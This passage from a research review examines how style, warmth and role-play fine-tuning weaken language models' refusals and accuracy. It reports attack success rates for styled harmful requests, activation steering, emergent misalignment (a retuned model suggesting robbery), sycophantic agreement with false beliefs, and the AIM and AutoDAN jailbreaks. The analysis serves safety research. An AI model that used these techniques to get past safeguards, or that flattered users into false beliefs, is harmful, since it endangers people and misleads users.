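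The average cosine similarities to harmful examples were tiny, at 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K (a set of school maths problems) and about −0.04 for random examples. A similarity of 0.01 seems too small to explain why training on 100 of those maths problems raised the attack success rate to 41.0%. The 41.0% result also may not be typical. Qi and colleagues trained the same Llama model on GSM8K and measured an attack success rate of only 3.3%, though with different test requests and a different judge.

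The formula also describes a single small step from the original weights, but real fine-tuning takes many steps, and the gradients change along the way. This may be why Guo and colleagues got only partial protection when they chose the examples that looked safest by a similar measure.

He et al. found that a change of format can be enough to weaken refusals. They didn't test warm or in-character replies, so it's unclear whether a change of tone has the same effect.

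### Harmful requests in a matching style

A third explanation concerns the style a user asks for, such as a list or a poem. If a model is trained on thousands of harmless requests for poems, it may come to treat asking for a poem as a sign that a request is harmless.

Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, first tested 36 aligned models without retuning them. They took 2,134 harmful requests from seven public test sets and removed the words that only set each request's form, such as "create a list of", leaving its harmful core. They then sent both versions to the models. The full requests had a higher attack success rate in 32 of the 36 models. Some of the difference may have arisen because a bare core is often a fragment that doesn't clearly ask for anything.

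In a more controlled test, the researchers added six different styles to 50 core harmful requests. Asking for Shakespearean English raised the attack success rate by an average of 28.7 percentage points across the 36 models. Asking for a news story raised it by 13.4 points, a poem by 10.2, and a list by only 1.5. The researchers also found that style phrases from successful harmful requests appeared more often in the instruction data behind the open OLMo models than phrases from failed ones.

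That is only a correlation, so Xiao and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning. They took 1,000 harmless Alpaca instructions, removed any style words, and made versions that asked for a list, a poem or no particular style. GPT-4o wrote the answers. The researchers fine-tuned all the weights of a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B on each version, then tested each copy on the 2,134 harmful requests in every style.

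Every version of the training data raised the attack success rate. The increase was steepest when the harmful requests asked for the same style as the training data, and it became prominent after about 400 training examples. Training on lists raised the rate most overall and also raised it for requests in other styles, while training on Alpaca's original mixture of styles raised it least. Replacing some of the styled examples with plain ones made the increase smaller.

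After training on "Create a list to...", the model was also more likely to comply with harmful requests that asked for a list in different words. The effect was much smaller for harmful requests that began with "Create" but didn't ask for a list, so the model wasn't just reacting to familiar words.

The researchers then trained three models on 10,000 examples in each of six styles. This table shows how many percentage points the attack success rate rose or fell on harmful requests in the same style as the training data:

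| Style | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +26.9 | +28.0 | +7.5 |
| Poem | +29.1 | +39.4 | +28.2 |
| News story | +39.7 | +34.2 | +1.6 |
| Legal document | +70.5 | +56.7 | +43.7 |
| Shakespearean English | −6.0 | +13.2 | +16.0 |
| Code | +11.4 | +36.0 | +2.9 |

The news stories are the clearest case of a matching style causing the problem. Training Llama on them raised its attack success rate by 34.2 points on harmful requests for news stories, but by only 0.8 points on the same requests in their original wording. A developer who tested the model only with the original wording would have missed nearly all of this increase.

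The explanation fits legal documents less well. Training Llama on them raised the rate by 56.7 points on requests for legal documents, but also by 52.3 points on the original wording, so most of the increase didn't depend on a matching style. The fall for Qwen on Shakespearean English is easier to explain, because the original model already complied with many harmful requests in that style.

Opening words may also explain some of these results. When Xiao and colleagues limited how much training could change the first few tokens, training Llama on poems raised the attack success rate by only 0.6 points, instead of 39.4. But training Gemma on Shakespearean English raised the rate by 26.7 points with the limit and 16.0 without it, so something other than the opening must have contributed.

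In these experiments, the user asks for the style. In personality training, the user usually writes normally and only the reply is warm or in character. The closest match to the experiments is probably a role-play service, where users often write in the style of the story. A model trained on harmless pirate adventures might be more likely to answer a harmful request written as part of a pirate story, though Xiao and colleagues didn't test this.

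### Personality and refusal inside the model

The fourth explanation involves the refusal direction, a direction in a model's activations associated with refusing. Researchers can find it in much the same way as a warmth vector, by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Moving the activations along this direction makes the model more likely to refuse, and moving them the opposite way makes it less likely to.

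Cosine similarity measures how far the direction for a personality trait overlaps with the refusal direction. If t is the trait direction and r is the refusal direction, both with length 1, then adding α · t to the activations moves them along r by

α · cos(t, r)

A negative cosine means that strengthening the trait also pushes the model away from refusing.

In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap for the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits in psychology. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average cosine similarity with the refusal direction was −0.16 for conscientiousness, −0.11 for agreeableness, −0.09 for openness, −0.03 for extraversion and +0.08 for neuroticism. So in this model, the directions for being careful and kind pointed slightly away from refusing.

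To see whether this affected behaviour, the researchers built 25 personas from different combinations of the traits, including a neutral one for comparison. They applied each persona to four models through a system prompt, and also applied all but the neutral one through activation steering. They then tested the models on about 380 harmful prompts.

One persona was both highly conscientious and highly agreeable. These are its attack success rates, with the average for all the steered personas in the last column:

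| Model | Neutral prompt | Conscientious and agreeable, by prompt | Conscientious and agreeable, by steering | All personas, by steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3% | 3.7% | 81.8% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.7% | 12.3% | 11.5% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8% | 7.5% | 23.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 3.5% |

On Llama, this persona was one of the safest when it came from a prompt and the most dangerous when it came from steering, exceeding even the 66.2% reached by a persona that combined narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. The steered model's harmful answers were still coherent and on topic.

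In Gemma and Qwen, by contrast, prompted personas were more dangerous on average than steered ones, with attack success rates between 25% and 32%. Steering toward any persona had little effect on Gemma or the larger Qwen model, while the smaller Qwen model showed a weaker version of the Llama result. Li and colleagues also tested two reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, at four times the steering strength. The careful, kind persona had an attack success rate of 60.0% on one of them, compared with 28.8% for a neutral persona, but didn't stand out on the other.

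The researchers checked whether steering had simply imposed the persona more strongly than the prompt did by having another model rate how strongly each trait showed in Llama's replies to everyday questions. Of the steering strengths they tried, the one in the table came closest overall to the effect of the prompts. In a smaller test with five personas, the ones that were safest when prompted still tended to be the most dangerous when steered, even at a quarter of that strength.

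The overlap with the refusal direction explains only part of this. Steering Llama towards low conscientiousness raised the attack success rate from 3.3% to 29.5%, but it should have strengthened refusals if the overlap were the main cause. High openness led to a higher attack success rate than high conscientiousness (81.0% against 77.2%), although it pointed less strongly away from refusing. In the smaller Qwen model, all five traits had the same orientation relative to refusal as in Llama, but steering did far less damage. Llama's refusals seem to have been fragile under steering in almost any direction, with the choice of trait affecting how much they weakened.

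Steering also differs from fine-tuning because it adds the same vector at every token, whatever the user has asked. Fine-tuning can teach a model to be warm in conversation while leaving its activations on dangerous requests mostly unchanged. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) likens steering with a single vector to using a "blunt instrument" and notes that fine-tuning can change behaviour more subtly. Li and colleagues found that even prompting and steering with the same persona produced very different activations, with cosine similarities of 0.11 to 0.20 in the layers they considered most important for safety.

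*Persona Non Grata* shows that personality and refusal can interact inside a model, but it doesn't show that training a model to be kind will weaken its refusals. A more direct test is to compare the directions for warmth and compliance in models trained to be warm.

### When narrow training changes the whole character

Training can change a model's character much more broadly than its developers intended. In emergent misalignment, a model trained to give bad answers in one subject also behaves badly in others. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4o to give incorrect advice about car maintenance, then asked it for ten ways to make money quickly. The original model suggested freelancing and selling valuables, but the retuned one began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

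The researchers looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that breaks a model's activations into many features, some of which people can interpret. One feature became much more active after training on incorrect answers than after training on correct ones. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable people, including a war criminal and a fictional villain. OpenAI called it the "misaligned persona" feature.

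Steering showed that the feature helped cause the behaviour. Adding it to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the retuned models' activations made such answers less frequent. Subtracting it almost eliminated misalignment in a model trained to write insecure code, but worked less well in one trained to give bad legal advice.

On this account, training on bad answers makes the model more likely to reply as a bad character. This fits Anthropic's description of the Assistant as one character among many. It would also explain why the change is easy to undo. When OpenAI fine-tuned the model it had trained on insecure code on 120 examples of secure code, the model's measured misalignment fell to 0%.

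In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) argue that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct and consistent. They call this persona-model collapse.

Researchers fine-tuned four large models, including GPT-4o, on insecure code, and separate copies on secure code as a control. Each version then played 100 characters and rated 30 statements about moral questions ten times each, on a scale from 0 to 5. The original GPT-4o gave all-or-nothing ratings (0 or 5) 19% of the time, compared with 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code.

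The models trained on insecure code also gave less consistent answers. The researchers' measure of how consistently a character answered the same question fell by an average of 75% after this training. It also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so ordinary fine-tuning caused most of the instability. When answers varied after secure-code training, they usually moved by one point, while the insecure-code models often changed theirs by two or more. Scores on a general knowledge test didn't fall detectably, so a general loss of ability is an unlikely explanation.

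The evidence from inside the models is weaker. Costa and Vicente examined one Qwen model and estimated how many independent directions in its activations distinguished 1,000 characters. At the final layer, training on insecure code reduced that number by 10.5% from the original model. The drop was about 7 percentage points larger than after training on secure code, but only about half a point larger when averaged over all layers. They had only one training run of each kind, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

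Aneja, Mittal and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Intrinsic Guardrails*. They mapped personality traits in the activations of aligned models and of versions corrupted by fine-tuning, and found that the traits were arranged in almost the same way in both. Trait directions taken from an original model could still control misbehaviour in its corrupted versions. Removing certain directions, including one for an "evil" persona, raised misalignment above 40%, while amplifying them reduced it to below 3%. These results are hard to reconcile with a general breakdown in how models represent character, but the two teams measured different things. A model could keep its traits in the same arrangement and still play individual characters less distinctly.

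Costa and Vicente accept that a model could both shift towards a darker character and become worse at keeping its characters distinct. They doubt that the shift explains everything, because the models trained on insecure code didn't answer like villains. When the original models played toxic characters, they rated statements about care and fairness low. The models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, mostly rated those statements high, along with everything else.

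The effect of personality training depends largely on whether the replies are accurate as well as friendly. Emergent misalignment starts with data that teaches bad behaviour, which warm replies normally don't contain. But a writer who wants a model to sound supportive might have it agree with a false belief or praise a risky plan, and those answers are incorrect even if they are kind. The experiments on emergent misalignment mostly measured answers to open-ended questions, so they don't show how much such data would weaken refusals. They do suggest that the damage might spread beyond the subjects in the training data.

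## Training for warmth

In 2026, two research teams published experiments that trained models to be warmer, starting from the same public collection of conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, found that the warm models made more factual errors and agreed with more false beliefs, but refused harmful requests about as often as before. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, argue that warmth training also makes models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Their tables give this claim only mixed support. After the main version of their warmth training, compliance with harmful instructions rose in two models and fell in two others. The evidence for lost accuracy is stronger, although a third team attributes most of the loss to fine-tuning in general.

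### The Oxford experiment

Ibrahim and colleagues took their training data from ShareGPT, a set of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. They filtered out unsuitable material, sorted the rest into six types (refusals, factual questions, creative writing, technical help, advice and everything else) and drew equally from each type. This gave them 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies.

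GPT-4o then rewrote every reply to sound like the user's closest friend. The researchers instructed it to use empathy, reassurance and informal language while keeping all the facts and adding little length. They checked 50 of the rewritten messages against the originals. They fine-tuned five models on the warm replies: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o.

The researchers measured warmth with a score called SocioT, which uses GPT-2, an old and small language model, to compare how probable a reply is after words like "My friend said" and after words like "The stranger said". Scores climbed steeply for two epochs and then levelled off, so they tested the models from the end of the second epoch. Human raters also found these versions warmer than the originals.

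Each model answered 500 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded so that the user seemed to be asking about a relative). It also answered 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models wrote free-text answers, which GPT-4o marked. After warmth training, error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. When the researchers asked whether Hitler died in Berlin or escaped to Argentina, the warm Mistral-Small began "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and treated the escape as a serious possibility.

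The researchers then repeated the questions with an added remark about the user's mood, the user's relationship with the model, or how much was at stake. In some versions the user also stated a wrong answer. On plain questions, warmth training added an average of 7.43 points to the error rate. It added 11.9 points when the user was sad, but only 5.24 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no clear difference. The warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals' when users stated a false belief, and 12.1 points higher when users also expressed an emotion.

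Yet in their abstract, Ibrahim and colleagues write that error rates rose by 10 to 30 points. The preprint helps to reconcile the figures. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, list the change for each model in 18 conditions, averaged over the four sets of questions. Here are four of those conditions, with the rise in error rate in percentage points:

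| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.09 | 2.27 | 6.80 | 6.90 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.76 | 11.45 | 4.48 | 10.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 | 12.96 | 5.24 | 15.06 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.11 | 9.15 | 13.37 | 13.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9.69 | 20.84 | 13.16 | 27.54 |

The plain-question column averages 6.8, and the 7.43 comes from a regression that adjusts for model and task. On plain questions, only Mistral-Small's error rate rose by more than 10 points. Across all 18 conditions for all five models, about a third of the rises were above 10 points, nearly all of them in Mistral-Small and Qwen, so "10 to 30" describes the bad cases and not the typical one. The rise was much larger with a sad user than on plain questions in Qwen and the two Llama models, but smaller in GPT-4o and Mistral-Small.

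Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) described the range as "up to 30% less accurate" in the university's press release, which confuses percentage points with percentages. In the worst case, Qwen's accuracy fell from 76.8% to 49.3% when the user was sad and held a false belief. That is a drop of 27.5 percentage points, or 36% in relative terms.

### Whether warmth is the cause

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the tone of the data, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than warmth explained the errors. The models mostly kept their general ability. Scores on MMLU and school maths problems barely changed, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies tended to contain more errors. But adjusting for length only reduced the effect of warmth from 7.43 points to 6.99.

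In their most important control, the researchers trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten by GPT-4o to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these "cold" models ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. In the preprint, Llama-70B's accuracy on plain questions rose from 78.3% to 85.4% after cold training. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones by a statistically significant margin in 79% of conditions. If training on these conversations were enough to cause the errors, the cold models should have made them too.

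The control isn't perfect. Besides removing warmth, the cold instructions told GPT-4o to deliver information efficiently and clearly, which might improve accuracy by itself. Training the cold version of GPT-4o was also unstable, so the researchers had to use a lower learning rate than for the warm one.

The researchers also tested asking for warmth in a system prompt, without changing the weights. This had a smaller and less consistent effect than training did. According to the preprint, Qwen-32B lost 4 points of accuracy on plain questions and 9 when the user stated a false belief. Llama-70B gained 4 points on plain questions, and its accuracy hardly changed when the user stated a false belief.

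Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that the Oxford team never trained a model on the same conversations with their tone left as it was. They rebuilt the ShareGPT data at about ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, and did this with three models of about 8 billion parameters. One copy of each model learned from ChatGPT's original replies and another from warm rewrites. In the table, each cell gives accuracy before training, then after training on the original replies, then after training on the warm ones:

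| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 74%, 65%, 65% | 82%, 73%, 76% | 73%, 70%, 71% |
| TriviaQA | 66%, 64%, 60% | 54%, 49%, 45% | 49%, 35%, 44% |
| MedQA | 59%, 57%, 56% | 66%, 63%, 62% | 68%, 58%, 59% |

Averaged over the nine results, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 59.3% with the original replies and to 59.8% with the warm ones, so warmth caused no further drop on these tests. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between long, rambling chats and short factual questions.

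This is hard to reconcile with the results for the cold models, which learned from the same kind of conversation and lost little or no accuracy. The quality of the replies may partly explain the difference. Shi and colleagues' neutral replies came straight from the ChatGPT of 2023 or earlier, while the cold replies had been processed by GPT-4o. If the older replies were worse to learn from, they could have hidden a real loss of accuracy caused by warmth.

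Shi and colleagues also used different tests. Their versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA were multiple-choice, which gives a model less room to agree with the user than writing freely does. They also didn't repeat the Oxford test of false beliefs. Their own sycophancy test asked for opinions on politics, philosophy and language research, and all three models sided with the user more than 93% of the time before any training, which left little room for an increase. Shi and colleagues make a good case that part of the accuracy loss comes from the conversations themselves, but they haven't ruled out that warmth adds to it, especially when a user is wrong.

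They did look at emotion, using models trained on a second dataset of questions closer to those in the tests. Adding sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 4 points in the original Llama and by 5 in a warm version, so the warm model wasn't much more sensitive. In the Oxford data, Llama-8B was one of the models that sadness affected most.

### Refusals after warmth training

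In the Oxford experiment, warmth training barely changed refusal rates on AdvBench. The largest change was in Llama-70B, from 95.4% to 93.5%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The rates for the other four models changed by less than one percentage point, and two of them rose.

The training data probably helped. Ibrahim and colleagues made refusals one of their six types of conversation, because leaving them out might have taught the models not to refuse. About a sixth of the conversations were therefore of this type, so the models saw many examples of declining warmly. Some of these weren't refusals of anything harmful, since the sorting program looked for phrases such as "Unfortunately" and "I apologize". Even so, the AdvBench result applies to warm data that includes refusals, and a developer who trains only on friendly small talk can't rely on it.

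Refusals did change on medical questions. Among roughly 14,000 replies, the original Llama-70B used refusal wording in 633, the warm version in 50 and the cold version in 710. Llama-8B's count fell from 708 to 56 after warmth training, while the counts for Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B rose slightly. The researchers excluded replies with refusal wording from their error rates. Answering an exam question isn't harmful in itself, and a warm model may decline in words that a phrase search misses. But a developer who looked only at AdvBench wouldn't know that the two Llama models had become much more likely to answer medical questions.

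Cheung and Yang used the Oxford team's rewriting instructions on 3,231 examples from ShareGPT and trained four smaller models. They then sent each model 300 harmful instructions, assembled in the same way as those of Qi and colleagues. They call the share that succeeded "jailbreak success", although these requests are plain and not disguised. A second set of 265 red-teaming prompts (prompts written to provoke harmful replies) did include 165 that used jailbreak techniques. These are the attack success rates before and after warmth training:

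| Model | 300 harmful instructions | 265 red-teaming prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 38.00% → 51.67% | 67.17% → 76.60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.33% → 49.00% | 78.49% → 32.08% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.67% → 36.00% | 78.11% → 78.11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.67% → 56.33% | 87.92% → 82.26% |

SmolLM3 is the only model that got worse on both tests. Qwen complied with more of the plain instructions but far fewer of the red-teaming prompts. Its 8.67-point rise on the plain instructions is also smaller than the unexplained variation in its rate before tuning. Across three experiments, Cheung and Yang recorded rates of 40.00%, 40.33% and 51.00% for the same untuned Qwen on the same test, although their settings should have produced identical replies each time.

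Some of the other training data had bigger effects. Training on 1,431 examples from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of short conversations about emotional experiences, raised Qwen's compliance with the harmful instructions from 40.00% to 75.00%, Mistral's from 59.67% to 88.33% and SmolLM3's from 36.67% to 59.00%. This data changes the length and subject of the replies as well as their tone. Training on warm rewrites of 1,000 mental-health conversations raised Qwen's rate from 51.00% to 74.00% but lowered SmolLM3's from 39.33% to 25.00%, whereas training on ShareGPT had raised SmolLM3's rate.

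Prompt type doesn't explain why the two teams disagree. Both mostly used plain harmful requests, and on the set that included jailbreaks, three of Cheung and Yang's four models did no worse after warmth training on ShareGPT.

The starting models do look different. Four of the five Oxford models refused more than 95% of AdvBench before training, including Llama-3.1-8B at 97.9%. Cheung and Yang could find only 54 AdvBench requests that their Llama-3.1-8B refused, and they describe it as having minimal safety alignment. Meta labels the aligned version "Instruct", and they leave that word out of the model's name, so they may have used the pretrained version. In that case, the fall from 95.67% to 56.33% would mean that the model learned to refuse from ShareGPT, and it would not be evidence about retuning an aligned model. Weak initial refusals don't fully explain the difference, though, because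 the Oxford team's Mistral-Small refused only 51.5% of AdvBench before warmth training and 52.1% after it.

Scoring is a more serious problem. Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each AdvBench reply began to help or showed willingness to, and compared a sample of its verdicts with human ones. Cheung and Yang searched for about 30 refusal phrases and counted a reply as harmful if it contained none of them. Their method would count "That worries me, what's going on?" as a harmful reply to a dangerous request. It could also mistake a harmful answer for a refusal if the answer began with an apology, and warm models apologise a lot. In one of the Oxford team's examples, the warm Mistral-Small opened an answer about Scottish politics with "I'm sorry for the mix-up earlier". Unless someone reads the replies, we can't tell how much of each change in the table is real.

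Cheung and Yang also trained their models much more heavily. They used a learning rate 20 times the one the Oxford team used for its open models, and a LoRA rank of 32 instead of 8. They trained for five epochs, while the Oxford team tested its models after two. Zhang and colleagues had found that raising the learning rate tenfold made safety losses much larger on most tasks. Heavy training could well explain the rise in SmolLM3, but it doesn't explain why Mistral improved.

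The third team, Shi and colleagues, got results closer to Oxford's. They trained for one epoch at a low learning rate and had GPT-4o judge replies to 700 requests from BeaverTails, a set of prompts covering 14 kinds of harm. After warmth training, the share of safe replies fell from 81% to 79% in Llama, from 93% to 89% in Qwen3 and from 90% to 86% in DeepSeek-R1. Training on the original, neutral replies gave 84% for Llama, 87% for Qwen3 and 89% for DeepSeek-R1, so it lowered Qwen3's safety slightly more than warmth training did.

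Light warmth training on data that includes refusals therefore seems to lower safety scores on plain harmful requests by at most a few points. Heavier training, or training on emotional data without refusals, may lower them much more, but Cheung and Yang's scoring leaves the size of that effect uncertain. None of the three teams tested warm versions of strongly aligned models against jailbreaks, the test developers would most want to see.

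### Warm replies to disagreeable users

Cheung and Yang also propose a remedy, which is to train the model on conversations where the users are blunt and sceptical and the replies stay kind without giving in. In most friendly conversations, being warm and doing what the user wants go together, so a model trained on them may learn the two as one habit. Training with blunt users gives the model a chance to learn warmth separately from compliance.

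Cheung and Yang chose this approach after a pilot in which they fine-tuned Llama on ten sets of conversations, one for the high end and one for the low end of each Big Five trait. The set with disagreeable users left the model least willing to comply with harmful instructions. They acknowledge some circularity, because they reused the same model and test in the main experiments.

For the full version, GPT-4o rewrote each ShareGPT user message to be more sceptical and direct without changing what the user wanted. It then wrote a reply that was warm and calm and that acknowledged any tension without returning the hostility. To find out which half mattered, the researchers trained other copies on the disagreeable messages with ChatGPT's original replies. These are the attack success rates:

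| Model and test | Before | Ordinary warmth training | Disagreeable users, original replies | Disagreeable users, warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B, harmful instructions | 38.00% | 51.67% | 18.00% | 42.33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmful instructions | 40.33% | 49.00% | 35.67% | 41.33% |
| Mistral-7B, harmful instructions | 60.67% | 36.00% | 32.33% | 26.67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful instructions | 95.67% | 56.33% | 22.33% | 27.67% |
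| SmolLM3-3B, red-teaming | 67.17% | 76.60% | 63.77% | 62.26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, red-teaming | 78.49% | 32.08% | 30.57% | 37.74% |
| Mistral-7B, red-teaming | 78.11% | 78.11% | 76.98% | 72.45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, red-teaming | 87.92% | 82.26% | 71.32% | 71.70% |

Cheung and Yang's results don't fully support their claim that the full pairing improves both rates on all four models. It did better than ordinary warmth training in seven of the eight comparisons, but Qwen did worse on the red-teaming prompts. SmolLM3 and Qwen also still complied with slightly more of the harmful instructions than their untuned versions did. Only three of the eight differences from ordinary warmth training remain significant after the researchers correct for multiple comparisons.

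They also report that Llama improved in every category of harm in this experiment, but they seem to have printed the wrong results. The category figures average 94.33%, 89.67% and 51.33%, which are exactly the overall rates from their earlier experiment with EmpatheticDialogues and an existing set of disagreeable conversations.

The ablation complicates the case for the remedy. Three of the four models complied with fewer harmful instructions when trained on disagreeable users with ChatGPT's original replies than when trained on the full pairing. Cheung and Yang answer that this version fails to make models warmer. On the SocioT score, that was true of Qwen and Mistral, which became colder, and nearly true of Llama. But SmolLM3 gained exactly as much warmth from the original replies as from the warm ones, and with the original replies it complied with less than half as many harmful instructions.

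SocioT may not be a reliable measure of warmth. Shi and colleagues found that it matched people's judgements of which of two replies was more empathetic in only 31% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-4o. Empathy isn't the same as warmth, though, and the Oxford team also had human ratings of warmth. Cheung and Yang had people check a sample of the rewritten training data, but not the finished models' replies.

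Two gaps in the design make it hard to attribute the improvement to the disagreeable users. Cheung and Yang didn't train a model on unmodified ShareGPT conversations. ChatGPT's original replies probably contain many phrases like "As an AI", which the scorer treats as refusals, so training on those replies might lower the measured rate however the user behaves. They also say their method needs no safety supervision, but they instructed GPT-4o to refuse harmful requests when needed and to avoid going along with manipulative users when it wrote the warm replies. The instructions for ordinary warmth training contained nothing similar.

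The remedy worked best on the mental-health data, where it beat ordinary warmth training on both tests in all four models. It cut SmolLM3's compliance with harmful instructions from 39.33% before training to 8.00%, but Qwen's still rose from 51.00% to 66.00%.

Some of the safer replies are also odd. When a user asked for torture instructions, a model with the full pairing apologised, said it was "not quite sure what you mean" and invited the user to explain. In a longer conversation about a hacking tool, another model answered five different questions with almost the same opening description. It revealed nothing dangerous, but it also stopped answering the harmless questions.

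To see what had changed inside the models, Cheung and Yang estimated activation directions for warmth and compliance and measured the absolute value of the cosine similarity between them. If warmth training weakens refusals by linking warmth to compliance, this value should increase.

| Model | Before | Ordinary warmth training | Full pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.846 | 0.029 | 0.026 |
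| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.074 | 0.037 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.049 | 0.021 | 0.017 |

Ordinary warmth training moved the directions for warmth and compliance apart in all four models, including SmolLM3 and Qwen, which became more compliant with plain harmful instructions. The full pairing produced a lower figure than ordinary training in three models, but by 0.004 at most. Cheung and Yang call the evidence exploratory. If anything, it counts against the idea that a shared direction for warmth and compliance caused the rise in harmful compliance.

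### Training for warmth and accuracy together

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy at the same time. They haven't tested either idea.

Shi and colleagues tried matching the tone to the task. They collected 4,803 questions similar to those in their tests and had GPT-4o answer directly on maths, logic and law, firmly when a user was wrong, professionally on medicine and safety, and warmly on mental health. In a second dataset, the answers to the same questions were all warm.

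The clearest difference was in honesty under pressure, measured with MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when someone pushes it to. Warm replies throughout lowered the honesty score in all three models, from 50% to 27% in Llama, from 31% to 22% in Qwen3 and from 68% to 55% in DeepSeek-R1. With matched tones, the scores were 42%, 51% and 62%, respectively. The drop in honesty with warm replies throughout is in tension with the paper's title.

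After tone matching, Llama still sided with the user's opinion 90.4% of the time, down from 96.3%. Safe replies rose by 8 points in Llama but fell by 8 in Qwen3. The models hardly became more empathetic, and the consistently warm versions scored highest for empathy in 17 of 18 comparisons with the originals and the matched-tone versions. A developer recovers some honesty mainly by giving up warmth in most conversations, which may be right for a general assistant but is not much use for a companion app.

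In a single trial on Qwen2.5-7B, the same team used reinforcement learning with a reward based mostly on empathy. Empathy on counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, and the share of safe replies stayed at 92%. TriviaQA accuracy and honesty on MASK each fell by about 6 points. The reward included a judge's opinion of accuracy but no check against known facts.

Experiments that involve no training suggest that warmth and sycophancy are loosely linked. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compares personas set by prompts in 13 models. More agreeable personas were more sycophantic in nine of the models, but most models were less sycophantic with a persona than without one.

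Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, steered a small Llama 2 model along separate directions for warmth and sycophancy. Steering it away from sycophancy cut its sycophancy score from 85.0 to 46.0, but also cut its warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5. Adding warmth at the same time raised the warmth score only to 30.0, because the two directions overlap. When the researchers adjusted the directions so that moving along one no longer moved the model along the other, warmth recovered to about 43, still below its original level, and sycophancy was 51.5. Steering towards warmth alone left sycophancy almost unchanged, at 84.5.

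## Training for characters and roles

Role-play training, which teaches a model to speak as someone else, can weaken refusals much more than warmth training does. One model's refusal rate fell by an average of almost 24 percentage points across 95 characters, whereas no model in the Oxford warmth experiment lost more than 2 points. Refusals weakened most with villains, but other characters can weaken them too, and some seem to make a model safer.

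### Ninety-five characters

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3-8B for each of 95 characters. The training data came from RoleBench, a public collection of questions with answers in character. The copies played their roles better than the original did: a score based on word overlap with reference answers rose from 19.62 to 27.32. But the average refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 98.46% to 74.78%, or by 23.7 percentage points. (The paper calls this a decline of 24.05%, which is the relative figure.)

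Of the ten characters the researchers studied more closely, four had mostly good personalities, four had mostly bad ones and two were hard to classify. The copy trained as Freddy Krueger, the murderer in the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films, refused only 23.5% of harmful requests. The copy trained as Gaston, the arrogant hunter in Disney's *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The Stephen Hawking copy refused 88.9%, and the copy trained as Queen Catherine, a shrewd but compassionate ruler, refused 94.0%.

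These figures count explicit refusals, which aren't quite the same as safe answers. GPT-4o judged only whether each reply openly rejected the question, so a joke that contained no harmful information counted as a failure. One test question was what would happen if the user gave their mother bleach to drink. The Gaston copy laughed at the idea and boasted that no one drinks like Gaston. That answer is bad because it contains no warning, but it doesn't help anyone do harm. The original model explained the danger and told the user to contact emergency services, which isn't an explicit refusal either. Answers that help someone do harm may therefore have increased less than refusals decreased.

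Zhao and colleagues also tried five kinds of jailbreak on three model families, training all the weights on each of the ten characters. The table shows the average refusal rate before and after role-play training, so higher is safer:

| Jailbreak | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM (asks the model to act without morals) | 100% → 53.2% | 92% → 68.2% | 6% → 7.5% |
| AutoDAN (automatically generated cover stories) | 100% → 29.9% | 47% → 65.7% | 31% → 12.2% |
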